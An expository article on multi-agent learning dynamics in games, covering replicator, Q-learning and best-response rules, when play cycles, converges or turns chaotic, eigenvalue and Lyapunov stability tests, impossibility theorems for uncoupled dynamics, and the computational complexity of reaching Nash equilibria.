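# When learning agents do not converge: cycles, bistability and quasi-periodic orbits

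## Learning agents, games and the patterns play can follow

The theory of learning in games studies agents that interact repeatedly and adjust their behaviour to the results. The agents may be people, animals or machines, and much the same equations appear in economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning. These equations describe the learning dynamics, the rule by which all the agents' strategies change together over time. A single learner in an unchanging environment is fairly easy to understand, since it drifts towards the action with the highest payoff. With two or more learners, each one's environment consists largely of other learners, so what one learns changes the payoffs the others learn from.

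Game theorists long assumed that this mutual adjustment would end in an equilibrium, a state that no agent has reason to leave. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, date the break with this assumption to 1964, when Lloyd Shapley published a game with three actions per player in which a natural way of learning never settles. Play in Shapley's game spirals away from the only equilibrium and eventually repeats a loop of six steps. Researchers have since found play that keeps changing without ever exactly repeating, play that is chaotic, and play that settles in different places depending on where it starts.

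### Games, mixed strategies and equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two agents each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point if the coins match, the second wins a point if they differ, and the other agent loses a point. Each cell below lists the first agent's payoff and then the second's.

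| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| First shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two payoffs always add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game.

A mixed strategy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. Let x be the probability that the first agent shows heads and y the probability that the second does. The pair (x, y) is a point in the unit square and describes the whole state of play. The first agent's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and the second's is the negative of that.

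A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. None of the four corners of the square qualifies, because at every corner one agent is losing and would do better to turn its coin over. The only equilibrium is the centre, x = y = 1/2, where heads and tails give each agent the same average payoff. An agent therefore loses nothing by drifting to another mixture while its opponent plays half and half, so it has no incentive to return to the centre.

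Rock-paper-scissors is the same kind of game with three actions. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The only equilibrium has both agents playing each action a third of the time. Each agent's three probabilities sum to one, so only two can vary freely. One agent's strategy is therefore a point in a triangle, and the joint state of two agents has four dimensions. With p players and N actions each, the joint state has (N − 1)p dimensions, or 57 for the three-player, twenty-action games that Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) simulated in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*.

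### Three learning rules

A game defines the agents' payoffs, but how their strategies change over time also depends on the learning rule. Most of the theory concerns three such rules.

**Replicator dynamics** make an action's probability grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄), with r̄ = Σⱼ xⱼ rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i, rᵢ is what that action earns on average against the others' current strategies, and r̄ is the agent's average payoff. Biologists devised the equation for populations, with xᵢ as the share of animals of type i. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) shows how it arises from learning. Each agent keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's total. Differentiating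 those probabilities with respect to time gives the replicator equation.

An agent can follow the rule if it knows what each of its own actions earns against the others' current play. If it sees only the payoff of the action it took, it can divide that payoff by the probability of having taken that action, which corrects for rare actions being observed less often. Because of the factor xᵢ in front, an action with probability zero stays at zero. Every corner of strategy space is therefore a fixed point of the replicator, including the four corners of matching pennies, none of which is an equilibrium.

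The replicator belongs to a wider family called follow-the-regularised-leader, in which each agent chooses the strategy that maximises its accumulated payoff minus a penalty for lopsided strategies. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) analyse the whole family in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*.

**Q-learning** is an algorithm from machine learning, and it proceeds in rounds. The agent keeps a number Qᵢ for each action, an estimate of what that action is worth, and after each round moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest reward:

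Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + α rᵢ(t)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and older rewards fade at the rate 1 − α per round. The agent then turns its estimates into probabilities by the Boltzmann rule:

xᵢ(t) = exp(Qᵢ(t)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ(t)/T)

The exploration rate T sets how readily the agent plays actions that look worse. Suppose one of two actions looks better by one point. The agent plays that action practically always at T = 0.1, about 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and only 55% of the time at T = 5.

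Most theorems concern a smooth version of this algorithm. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive it in a few steps. They divide time into short intervals and suppose that within each interval the agent samples its actions often enough to learn their average rewards. As the intervals shrink, the update becomes dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ). They then differentiate the Boltzmann rule, substitute this expression, and use the fact that a difference between two Q-values equals T times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The Q-values drop out, and after a change in the unit of time what remains is the Q-learning dynamics:

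dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄ + T Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ))

This is the replicator equation plus a term, with strength T, that raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. The agent needs to know only the rewards of its own actions. Sato and Crutchfield emphasize in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* that their learners do not know they are in a game, whereas players in classical game theory know the game exactly and know one another's strategies.

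Exploration also shifts the fixed points of the Q-learning dynamics, which are quantal response equilibria (QRE). In a QRE, every agent favours better actions but still tries worse ones, choosing action i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/T), where the rewards are computed at the equilibrium itself. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) note in *Convergence and Connectivity* that a QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium as T goes to zero. In matching pennies the two coincide at every T, because both actions earn the same when each player chooses evenly between them.

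**Best-response dynamics** move each agent steadily towards its best reply to the others' current strategies:

dx/dt = BR(x) − x

Here x stands for the agents' combined strategies and BR(x) for the best replies to them. Each agent must know enough about its own payoffs and the others' current strategies to pick its best action. The rule is the continuous-time relative of fictitious play, Shapley's natural way of learning, in which each player replies to the record of the others' past play. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes how the strategy moves in a straight line toward the best reply, slowing as it approaches, and turns sharply when a different action becomes the best reply. The equation allows more than one direction only when best replies tie, and Biggar and Papadimitriou point out that the path is unique from almost every starting point.

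### One lap of matching pennies

Putting the payoffs of matching pennies into the replicator equation takes two lines of algebra. Heads earns the first agent 2y − 1 and its average payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), so heads beats the average by 2(1 − x)(2y − 1). The second agent's calculation is the same with x and y exchanged and the sign reversed:

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

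The bracket at the end of each equation sets the direction in which that agent's strategy changes. The first agent is rewarded for matching, so it moves towards heads whenever the second shows heads more than half the time. The second is rewarded for differing, so it moves away from heads whenever the first favours them. An agent's own distance from equilibrium enters its equation only through the factor x(1 − x) or y(1 − y), which affects the speed of change but never its direction.

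Suppose play starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5. The first agent is showing mostly heads, so the second does better by moving towards tails, and y falls. Once y is below 0.5, the first agent does better with tails, so x falls too. When x reaches 0.5, y is down to 0.2, so the first agent keeps moving towards tails. It is now showing mostly tails, which makes heads the better choice for the second agent, and y rises. When y is back at 0.5, x has reached its lowest point, 0.2. The second agent keeps moving towards heads until y reaches 0.8. The first agent follows it towards heads, and play returns to exactly x = 0.8 and y = 0.5.

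Each agent always reacts sensibly to the other's current behaviour, but it overshoots because its reason to move disappears only when the other returns to one half. With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, play moves clockwise around the centre of the square. Different starting points can give different closed loops, which are small and nearly circular close to the centre and larger and squarer near the edges. The loops close exactly because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along each path. A small loop takes about 6.3 units of time, and large ones take longer because play becomes very slow near the corners.

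In the same game, the other two rules produce inward spirals instead of loops. Under Q-learning dynamics, the spiral comes from exploration, which adds a steady pull towards the centre. At T = 0.1, each lap near the centre is a little over half as wide as the one before. Kianercy and Galstyan proved that with two agents and two actions, limit cycles can't occur at any positive T. They suspected that earlier reports of such cycles were really cases of very slow convergence. Under best-response dynamics, the spiral is made of straight segments. A lap that starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 returns to y = 0.5 at about x = 0.59. So even in the simplest competitive game, whether learning converges depends on the learning rule.

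### What long-run play looks like in strategy space

A **fixed point** is a state that the learning dynamics leave unchanged, so it appears as a single dot in strategy space. Play can reach a fixed point and stay there only if it is stable, meaning that paths that start near it remain near it. The fixed points that matter most in practice are those that draw nearby paths in.

A **limit cycle** is an isolated closed loop. Nearby paths spiral on both sides of it, and they wind onto it if it is stable. Agents on a limit cycle repeat the same sequence of strategies with the same period, regardless of exactly how they started. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors variant in which best-response dynamics settle on a triangular limit cycle. Replicator dynamics have no limit cycle in that game, and play moves away from their central fixed point. Under a third rule,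 which smooths the best response much as the Boltzmann rule does, play settles at a fixed point.

Matching pennies under replicator dynamics has a **family of closed orbits**, nested inside one another. Recorded play on one of these orbits may look the same as play on a limit cycle, but the two respond differently to a small push. Play on a stable limit cycle returns to its old loop, while play in a family of closed orbits continues along a neighbouring one.

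With more dimensions, the motion can combine two or more rhythms. If the rhythms have no common period, the path is a quasi-periodic orbit. It winds around a **torus**, a doughnut-shaped surface, returning arbitrarily close to earlier points without ever exactly repeating. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield simulated replicator play of ordinary rock-paper-scissors and found such orbits from almost every starting point. Some of the tori were knotted. A plot of one agent's triangle shows a dense rosette because it projects a four-dimensional path onto two dimensions.

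Closed and quasi-periodic orbits are both recurrent, meaning they return arbitrarily close to their starting point again and again. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that almost every path is recurrent when agents using follow-the-regularised-leader rules play a zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Recurrence is weaker than periodicity, and a recurrent path can move very irregularly between returns.

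**Chaos** is bounded motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two runs that begin almost identically soon diverge, although both stay inside strategy space and may keep visiting the same regions. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which nearby paths separate, and a positive value usually indicates chaos. When plotted, a chaotic path forms a tangle that fills a region and never closes into a loop. In some of Sanders and colleagues' simulations, the probability of a single action varied over time by as much as a factor of 10²⁰.

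Small changes to the payoffs and to the agents' memory can make rock-paper-scissors produce nearly all of these patterns. Sato and Crutchfield changed only the rewards for ties. Their agents forget old rewards at a rate that corresponds to T, which they set at 0.01. With a tie worth 0.5 to one agent and 0.025 to the other, play approached a limit cycle. With the second reward at −0.365, it became chaotic. Sato and colleagues show that play can also settle at the centre. With tie rewards of 0.5 and −0.3 and the second agent's forgetting rate at 0.01, this happens once the first agent's rate exceeds about 0.055.

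### Whether play settles, and where

A path converges if it approaches a fixed point instead of continuing to move. Bistability involves comparing paths from different starting states, because a bistable system has two stable long-run outcomes under the same conditions and the starting state determines which one it reaches. A system with more than two such outcomes is multistable. The set of starting states that lead to a given outcome is that outcome's basin of attraction.

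A change of one sign in matching pennies separates the two ideas. Let the second agent also win when the coins match. The game becomes one of coordination, and the minus sign in the second replicator equation disappears:

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = 2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Now each agent moves towards whatever the other favours. If x + y is greater than 1 at the start, both end up always showing heads; if it is less than 1, both end up always showing tails. The diagonal x + y = 1 separates the two basins of attraction. Play that starts exactly on the diagonal goes to the centre, but the slightest disturbance can then move it away for good. Every path in this game converges, so a test for convergence is positive, but it does not show whether the agents will end on heads or tails, which may be the only result that matters.

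A system's long-run behaviour can depend on its starting point without the system being bistable. In the original matching pennies, the starting point decides which loop the agents follow for ever, but the system is not bistable because no loop attracts nearby paths. The same is true of a zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives one agent 0.5 and the other -0.5. Sato and Crutchfield found that some starting points in that game led to tori and others to chaos. The alternatives in a bistable system also don't have to be fixed points. In principle, one basin could lead to a fixed point and another to a cycle, although Sanders and colleagues, who often saw several fixed points in one game, never saw several basins when the long-run motion was a limit cycle or chaos.

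### When averages settle and play does not

In the matching-pennies example above, the first agent's probability of heads swings between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Over each lap, both agents' probabilities of heads average exactly 0.5, the equilibrium value. Someone who recorded only the overall frequency of heads would wrongly conclude that both agents had learned to play the equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm explain this through the gap between an agent's accumulated scores for heads and for tails. After a time t, the gap equals its initial value plus t times the difference between what heads and tails earn against the opponent's average strategy. Play circles without approaching the edge of the square, so the gap stays bounded. Dividing by t shows that the payoff difference tends to zero. Heads and tails earn the same only against an average strategy of one half, so the opponent's average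 must approach one half, whether or not the strategies themselves stop moving. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved the result for all two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action.

The guarantee does not cover every game in which play cycles. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite an older theorem about fictitious play in two-player games with an equilibrium that uses every action. It shows that if play repeats a sequence of more than four steps, the averages also fail to converge. Chaos can also leave agents worse off. In the model in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, agents who learn with fixed step sizes have worse time-averaged payoffs than at equilibrium. A claim that learning converges is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the strategies converge or only their averages.

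### The order of work

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) summarises general results for the replicator dynamic. The dynamic converges in potential games, where a single function gives what any agent gains by switching strategy. It cycles in zero-sum games and is chaotic in several other classes. Most real systems do not fit neatly into any of these classes, so researchers have to analyse them case by case.

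The analysis begins with writing down the dynamics, as above for matching pennies. The next step is to find the equilibria and use the eigenvalues of a matrix to test whether play that starts near one stays near it. If play doesn't stay near any equilibrium, one looks for cycles that attract it and for conserved quantities that keep it circulating. Mapping starting points to outcomes then shows whether more than one outcome is possible. With many agents, one must also consider the network of who interacts with whom, since it can change all the earlier answers.

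So far the agents have been idealised as learning smoothly. Real algorithms take finite steps, react late and learn from noisy rewards, so the predictions need correcting before they are compared, first with recorded play and then with experiments on people, language models and pricing software. The decision whether and how to stabilise the system comes last, because a remedy for a cycle can be useless or harmful when the problem is that the system is in the basin of attraction of a bad outcome.

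## Checking whether play can settle at an equilibrium

After writing down the learning dynamics, an analyst first checks whether play near an equilibrium moves towards or away from it. This requires calculating only a few derivatives.

### The eigenvalue test

The test begins with the fixed points, the states at which every rate of change is zero. Close to a fixed point, the dynamics are almost linear. The coefficients form the Jacobian matrix J, whose entry in row i and column j is the change in the speed of variable i per unit of shift in variable j. A small displacement d from the fixed point obeys dd/dt = J d, so it grows or shrinks like exp(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of J. The real part of λ is the growth rate, and the imaginary part is the rotation speed.

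- If all real parts are negative, every small displacement dies out exponentially. The fixed point is asymptotically stable, meaning that play starting near it stays near it and approaches it.
- If any real part is positive, play leaves, except from a thin set of starting points.
- If no real part is positive but some are zero, the test is undecided, because the outcome depends on the terms that the linear approximation leaves out.

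For matching pennies under replicator dynamics, the first agent's equation is dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1). Its derivative with respect to x is 2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1), which is 0 at the centre, and its derivative with respect to y is 4x(1 − x), which is 1 there. The second agent's equation gives −1 and 0. With a semicolon between the rows, the Jacobian is

J = (0, 1; −1, 0)

and its eigenvalues are +i and −i. Small displacements rotate by one radian per unit of time, so a lap takes 2π units. The test cannot show whether the laps close, since a very slow spiral in either direction would have the same eigenvalues. The constant product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) has already shown that they do.

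Q-learning dynamics add T x(1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x) to the first agent's equation and the same expression in y to the second's. At the centre the derivative of this term is −T, so the Jacobian becomes (−T, 1; −1, −T), with eigenvalues −T + i and −T − i. Any exploration (T > 0) therefore turns the circling into an inward spiral. A lap still takes 2π, but each lap multiplies the distance from the centre by exp(−2πT). At T = 0.01 that factor is 0.94, so play needs about eleven laps to halve its distance, and a short recording could easily be mistaken for a cycle.

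Corners are even easier to check under replicator dynamics, because the eigenvalue for each unused action is the payoff the agent would gain by switching to it. When both agents show heads in matching pennies, switching would lower the first agent's payoff by 2 and raise the second's by 2, so the eigenvalues are −2 and +2 and play moves away from that corner. In the coordination version, where both agents win by matching, switching would lower either agent's payoff by 2, so both eigenvalues are −2 and play settles there. Play also settles at every other strict equilibrium, where each agent's action is strictly better than its alternatives.

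The Jacobian at the centre of the coordination game is (0, 1; 1, 0), with eigenvalues +1 and −1. The eigenvector for −1 lies along the diagonal that separates the two basins of attraction. Under Q-learning, the eigenvalues become 1 − T and −1 − T, so the centre is stable only when T exceeds 1.

The off-diagonal entries are why several learners can circle when a single one can't. For a single learner, the Jacobian is a matrix of second derivatives of one function, so it is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, and the learning dynamics don't rotate. With two learners, the entries above and below the diagonal come from different payoffs, and in matching pennies they have opposite signs. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, point out that when each agent follows the gradient of its own cost, the group generally doesn't follow the gradient of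 any single function. They also construct games with continuous choices in which gradient learning is attracted to points where some agent could still do better by deviating. A stable fixed point in such games is therefore not necessarily an equilibrium, so both properties need checking.

The test also applies only near a fixed point and requires smooth dynamics. Best-response dynamics are discontinuous at the centre of matching pennies, so they have no Jacobian there.

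### Games in which play is sure to settle

To show that play also settles from distant starting points, one looks for a Lyapunov function, which only rises, or only falls, along every path. Such a function rules out cycles, because a path that returned to its start would bring the function back to its starting value.

Potential games come with one. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define a weighted potential game as one with a single function φ of everyone's actions that tracks all the agents' incentives. When agent k switches from action j to action i and the others stay put, its payoff changes by w(φ(i) − φ(j)), where w is a positive constant for that agent. The coordination game qualifies, since both agents receive the same payoff and that payoff can serve as the potential. In mixed strategies it is Φ = (2x − 1)(2y − 1). Along a replicator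 path it changes at the rate

dΦ/dt = 4x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² + 4y(1 − y)(2x − 1)²

Neither term can be negative, so the common payoff rises until play reaches a fixed point.

This still holds when agents explore. Leonardos and Piliouras show that Q-learning dynamics are replicator dynamics in an altered game, where each agent also receives a bonus for the evenness of its own mixture. The bonus is T times the entropy H = −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ. Because it doesn't depend on what the other agents do, the altered game still has a potential. If all the weights are 1, this potential is Φ plus the sum of the agents' bonuses, and it rises along every path except at fixed points. Play converges to the set of QRE even if the agents explore at different rates, but this result doesn't determine which QRE it reaches. At T = 0.5 the coordination game has three: the centre, one in which both agents show heads about 98%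 of the time, and the mirror image with tails.

In a zero-sum game there is no common payoff to climb, but the distance from equilibrium can do the same job. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the QRE p and the current strategies x:

D(p‖x) = Σₖ Σᵢ pₖᵢ ln(pₖᵢ/xₖᵢ)

Here k runs over the agents and i over their actions. D is zero when x = p and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change along a Q-learning path has a part that comes from the payoffs and a part that comes from exploration. The payoff part cancels, because whatever one agent gains the others lose, and this remains:

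dD/dt = −Σₖ Tₖ [D(pₖ‖xₖ) + D(xₖ‖pₖ)]

The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at p. Play therefore approaches p exponentially fast from every starting point that gives all actions positive probability, and there can be only one QRE. The proof also covers any number of agents who play two-player games with their neighbours on a network, provided that all the agents' payoffs, weighted if necessary, sum to zero.

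When every T is zero and the equilibrium uses every action, D stays constant instead. In matching pennies, D equals −½ ln(16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)), which is another form of the conserved product. One formula therefore covers both circling under replicator dynamics and settling under Q-learning.

The guarantee requires all agents to explore, though with two agents, one explorer may be enough. If only the first agent in matching pennies explores, the Jacobian at the centre is (−T, 1; −1, 0), and both eigenvalues have negative real parts. Leonardos and colleagues saw the same in simulations of an asymmetric version of the game. They also simulated a chain of seven agents, in which each agent earned a point for matching the next agent and a point for differing from the previous one. When only agents 1, 2 and 3 explored, agents 4 and 6 ended at different mixtures in different runs. When all seven explored,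 every run led to the same QRE.

Few real games are exactly zero-sum. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) extends the argument to games that are close to zero-sum, where play ends in a region around the QRE that shrinks as the lowest exploration rate rises. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a theorem that Q-learning dynamics converge to a single fixed point in any finite game once the exploration rate T is high enough. The required T depends partly on the interaction network. But agents who explore a great deal respond little to their payoffs, so they may settle at a point close to random play. Learners who never converge can even do better than they would at the equilibrium, under a condition given in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023).

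### Why mixed equilibria rarely attract play

Without exploration, an agent that drifts away from a mixed equilibrium has no incentive to return, because its own mixture does not affect what its actions earn. The Jacobian entries for an agent's reaction to its own displacement, which include the diagonal entries, are therefore zero, as in matching pennies. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Here the trace is zero, so the eigenvalues' real parts cannot all be negative. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) cites versions of this argument going back to 1985.

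If all the real parts are zero, the neglected terms could still pull play towards the equilibrium. For follow-the-regularised-leader rules, the family that includes the replicator, a volume argument rules this out. Each agent can be described by the differences between the running payoff totals of its actions. These differences change at rates that depend only on the other agents' strategies, so the motion can change the shape of a region of states but not its volume, and the region cannot shrink to a point. For these rules only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, and a game such as matching pennies has none.

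Exploration makes the trace negative. With two actions, an agent's reaction to its own displacement at a QRE is −T, so stability becomes possible, although the centre of the coordination game shows that a small T may not be enough. So and Ma work out which mixed equilibria play can approach with such smoothing. In their model, agents move in small steps towards a smoothed best reply, and a smoothing parameter sets how closely the resting point approximates the Nash equilibrium. They define local uniform stability, a condition on how payoffs vary around an equilibrium. If it holds, play can approach the equilibrium to any accuracy with small enough steps, and the error falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds. If even a weaker version fails, which applies only at the equilibrium itself, some rules of this type cannot get closer than a certain distance, whatever their step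 size.

As So and Ma prove, the condition implies that the agents cannot all gain by moving away from the equilibrium together, once one disregards the parts of each payoff that the agent's own choice does not affect. The centre of matching pennies meets the condition because one agent's gain is the other's loss. The centre of the coordination game does not. Both agents earn 0 there on average and would earn 1 if they always showed heads, so they benefit from its instability. A strict equilibrium, however, can be stable even when both agents would gain by leaving it together. In the prisoner's dilemma each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so learning settles firmly on mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

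### What agents cannot learn from their own payoffs

Exploration stabilizes play by moving the resting point from a Nash equilibrium to a QRE. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves a limit on how generally uncoupled learning rules can reach the Nash equilibrium itself. A rule is uncoupled if the change in an agent's strategy depends on everyone's current strategies and the agent's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Replicator, Q-learning and best-response dynamics are all uncoupled. The paper shows that no smooth uncoupled rule can ensure that, in every game with a single equilibrium, play converges to it and all the eigenvalues there have negative real parts. The proof does not assume that agents are rational, or even that they try to raise their payoffs.

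One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced, in which three agents stand in a circle and each wants to differ from the next. Agent i earns aᵢ if it plays its first action and the next agent plays its second, 1 in the reverse case, and 0 if the two play the same. The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all close to 1. Let xᵢ be the probability that agent i plays its first action. Agent 3 is willing to mix only if its two actions earn the same, which requires a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁. At equilibrium x₁ is therefore a₃/(1 + a₃), so agent 1's equilibrium strategy depends on a payoff of agent 3 that agent 1 does not know. The proof turns this into a contradiction:

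1. Start with all three numbers at 1. The only equilibrium has every agent mixing half and half.
2. Raise a₃ to 1.1. Agent 1's equilibrium strategy moves to about 0.524, and the other two stay at one half. A rule that converges in this new game must stand still at the new equilibrium.
3. Agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it cannot tell them apart and must behave identically in both. In the original game, too, it must stand still at 0.524 when the others are at one half.
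4. Other values of a₃ extend this to every x₁ close to one half. In the original game agent 1 therefore doesn't react to its own displacement, and its diagonal entry in the Jacobian is zero.
5. The same reasoning applies to agents 2 and 3. The trace is zero, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts.

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) describes a₃ as a parameter hidden from agent 1. In the previous section, the trace was zero because payoffs are linear in an agent's own mixture. Here it is zero because of this lack of information alone, so the result applies even to rules unrelated to seeking payoffs.

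Under replicator dynamics, the eigenvalues in the original game are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i. The complex pair has a positive real part, so play spirals away from the equilibrium. Q-learning with T above 1/4 settles there, but this doesn't refute the theorem, because in the neighbouring game with a₃ = 1.1 the QRE differs from the Nash equilibrium and Q-learning doesn't converge to the Nash equilibrium.

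The proof needs only an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of games, but that neighbourhood has to include games that differ in the hidden payoffs. This is why the result does not apply to zero-sum and potential games. If an agent's rule is designed only for zero-sum games, for example, the agent's own payoffs determine its opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to such a family gives an agent information about the other agent.

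### Chain recurrence and a ring of equilibria

Knowing everyone's payoffs does not remove every obstacle to reaching an equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023) places no limit on what the agents know. It requires only that the dynamics be continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so the current state alone determines what happens next.

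They define convergence for such a broad class using chain recurrence, an idea of the mathematician Charles Conley. A state is chain recurrent if, for every positive ε, play that starts there can return by following the dynamics for a while, making a jump smaller than ε, and repeating these two steps as needed. Fixed points, closed orbits and quasi-periodic orbits all consist of chain recurrent states.

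Conley proved that every such system, even a chaotic one, has a function that falls along all paths outside the chain recurrent set and stays constant on each connected piece of it, so learning always settles in this weak sense. The result is more informative when the set is small. For the coordination game under replicator dynamics, the set consists of five points, the four corners and the centre. For matching pennies, it is the whole square, because small jumps can carry play from any loop to the next, so the theorem doesn't rule out any part of the square.

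Milionis and colleagues look for dynamics whose chain recurrent set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria. They prove that none exist for a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens devised.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six combinations of pure actions are equilibria: AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA, with the row agent's action first. The mixtures between neighbours in this list, and between the last and the first, are equilibria too. Together, these equilibria form a six-sided ring in the four-dimensional strategy space.

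Some starting points must never reach this ring. If the ring attracted every starting point, the dynamics would eventually carry the whole strategy space into a thin tube around it. Strategy space is solid, so a film can be stretched across the ring, like soap across a wire loop. The dynamics are continuous, so they would carry this film into the tube without tearing it. The film's rim would still run once around the ring, which is impossible because no film inside the tube can span the hole. The published proof makes the same comparison with the Conley index, an algebraic record of holes, which differs between the ring and the whole space.

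Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain how much this result depends on its assumptions. A ring of equilibria requires a coincidence of payoffs that nondegenerate games exclude, and almost all games are nondegenerate. The definition of convergence is also demanding, because it treats all the equilibria on the ring as one resting place. Even in the Kohlberg–Mertens game, a rule that moves play straight towards one chosen equilibrium converges. For nondegenerate games, Milionis and colleagues construct dynamics that meet their full requirement. Play moves in a straight line towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total amount the agents could gain by best replies, so it also stands still at any other equilibrium.

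The obstruction remains even if we accept ε-approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than ε by switching. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game these states form a thickened ring, which keeps its hole for values of ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Slight changes to the payoffs do not fill the hole, so the impossibility extends to a set of games with positive measure, meaning that random payoffs would produce such a game with positive probability. The theorem excludes dynamics whose chain recurrent states are exactly the approximate equilibria, but play can still end at one of them, as it does under the straight-line rule.

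### Escaping through randomness and memory

Both impossibility theorems concern deterministic rules that react only to the current state. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell show that agents who randomize and recall the last two periods can follow rules that reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in any game that has one. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those periods and its own was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. A combination of actions that isn't an equilibrium cannot last for ever, because at least one agent isn't playing a best reply and so picks at random.

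This is closer to blind search than to learning, and it can take a very long time. With ten agents, three actions each and a single pure equilibrium, a round of random choices has a 1 in 59,049 chance of hitting the equilibrium, and the agents must hit it again in the next round before they stop. A survey by Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong describes other procedures that bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game, some of which work without agents seeing one another's actions. Memory can also help without random search. Rules that respond to both the level and the trend of payoffs can converge locally to any isolated equilibrium that uses every action, although no single rule of this kind works in every game.

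Less memory is enough if one accepts failure in a small fraction of games. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, study agents who see only the last period. In each round, every agent either switches to its best reply or, with some probability, repeats its previous action. They show that this rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium in all but a small fraction of the games that have one and in which agents' preferences have no ties. The fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of agents, as long as each has few actions relative to that number. This works because, in nearly all of these games, agents switching to best replies one at a time can get from any combination of actions that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. Potential games, in contrast, are extremely rare among them.

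The count treats all preference orderings as equally likely, but they may not be in the games people actually play. It also provides no information about games without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, and Johnston and colleagues do not address how long convergence takes.

### The computational cost of reaching equilibrium

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some power of its size. The class P contains the tractable problems, and PPAD contains those that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. Most researchers believe that PPAD is larger than P, in which case no algorithm finds equilibria efficiently in all games. Learning might still reach an equilibrium over a great many steps. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a locally tractable rule, meaning one whose steps are each easy to compute, can converge to a Nash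 equilibrium in every game.

The direction in which the straight-line rule moves from a starting point cannot be computed efficiently unless P equals PPAD. That direction defines a line that passes through an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. Computing the direction efficiently would therefore make it possible to find an equilibrium efficiently, which is a hard problem. They also construct a second family of convergent dynamics, which cuts strategy space into slabs and steers play towards a different equilibrium in each. Computing these dynamics efficiently would also imply that NP equals RP, which researchers believe is false. A more general theorem covers any convergent rule with an easily computed Lyapunov function. If the direction of motion under such a rule could be computed efficiently, PPAD would equal its subclass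 CLS.

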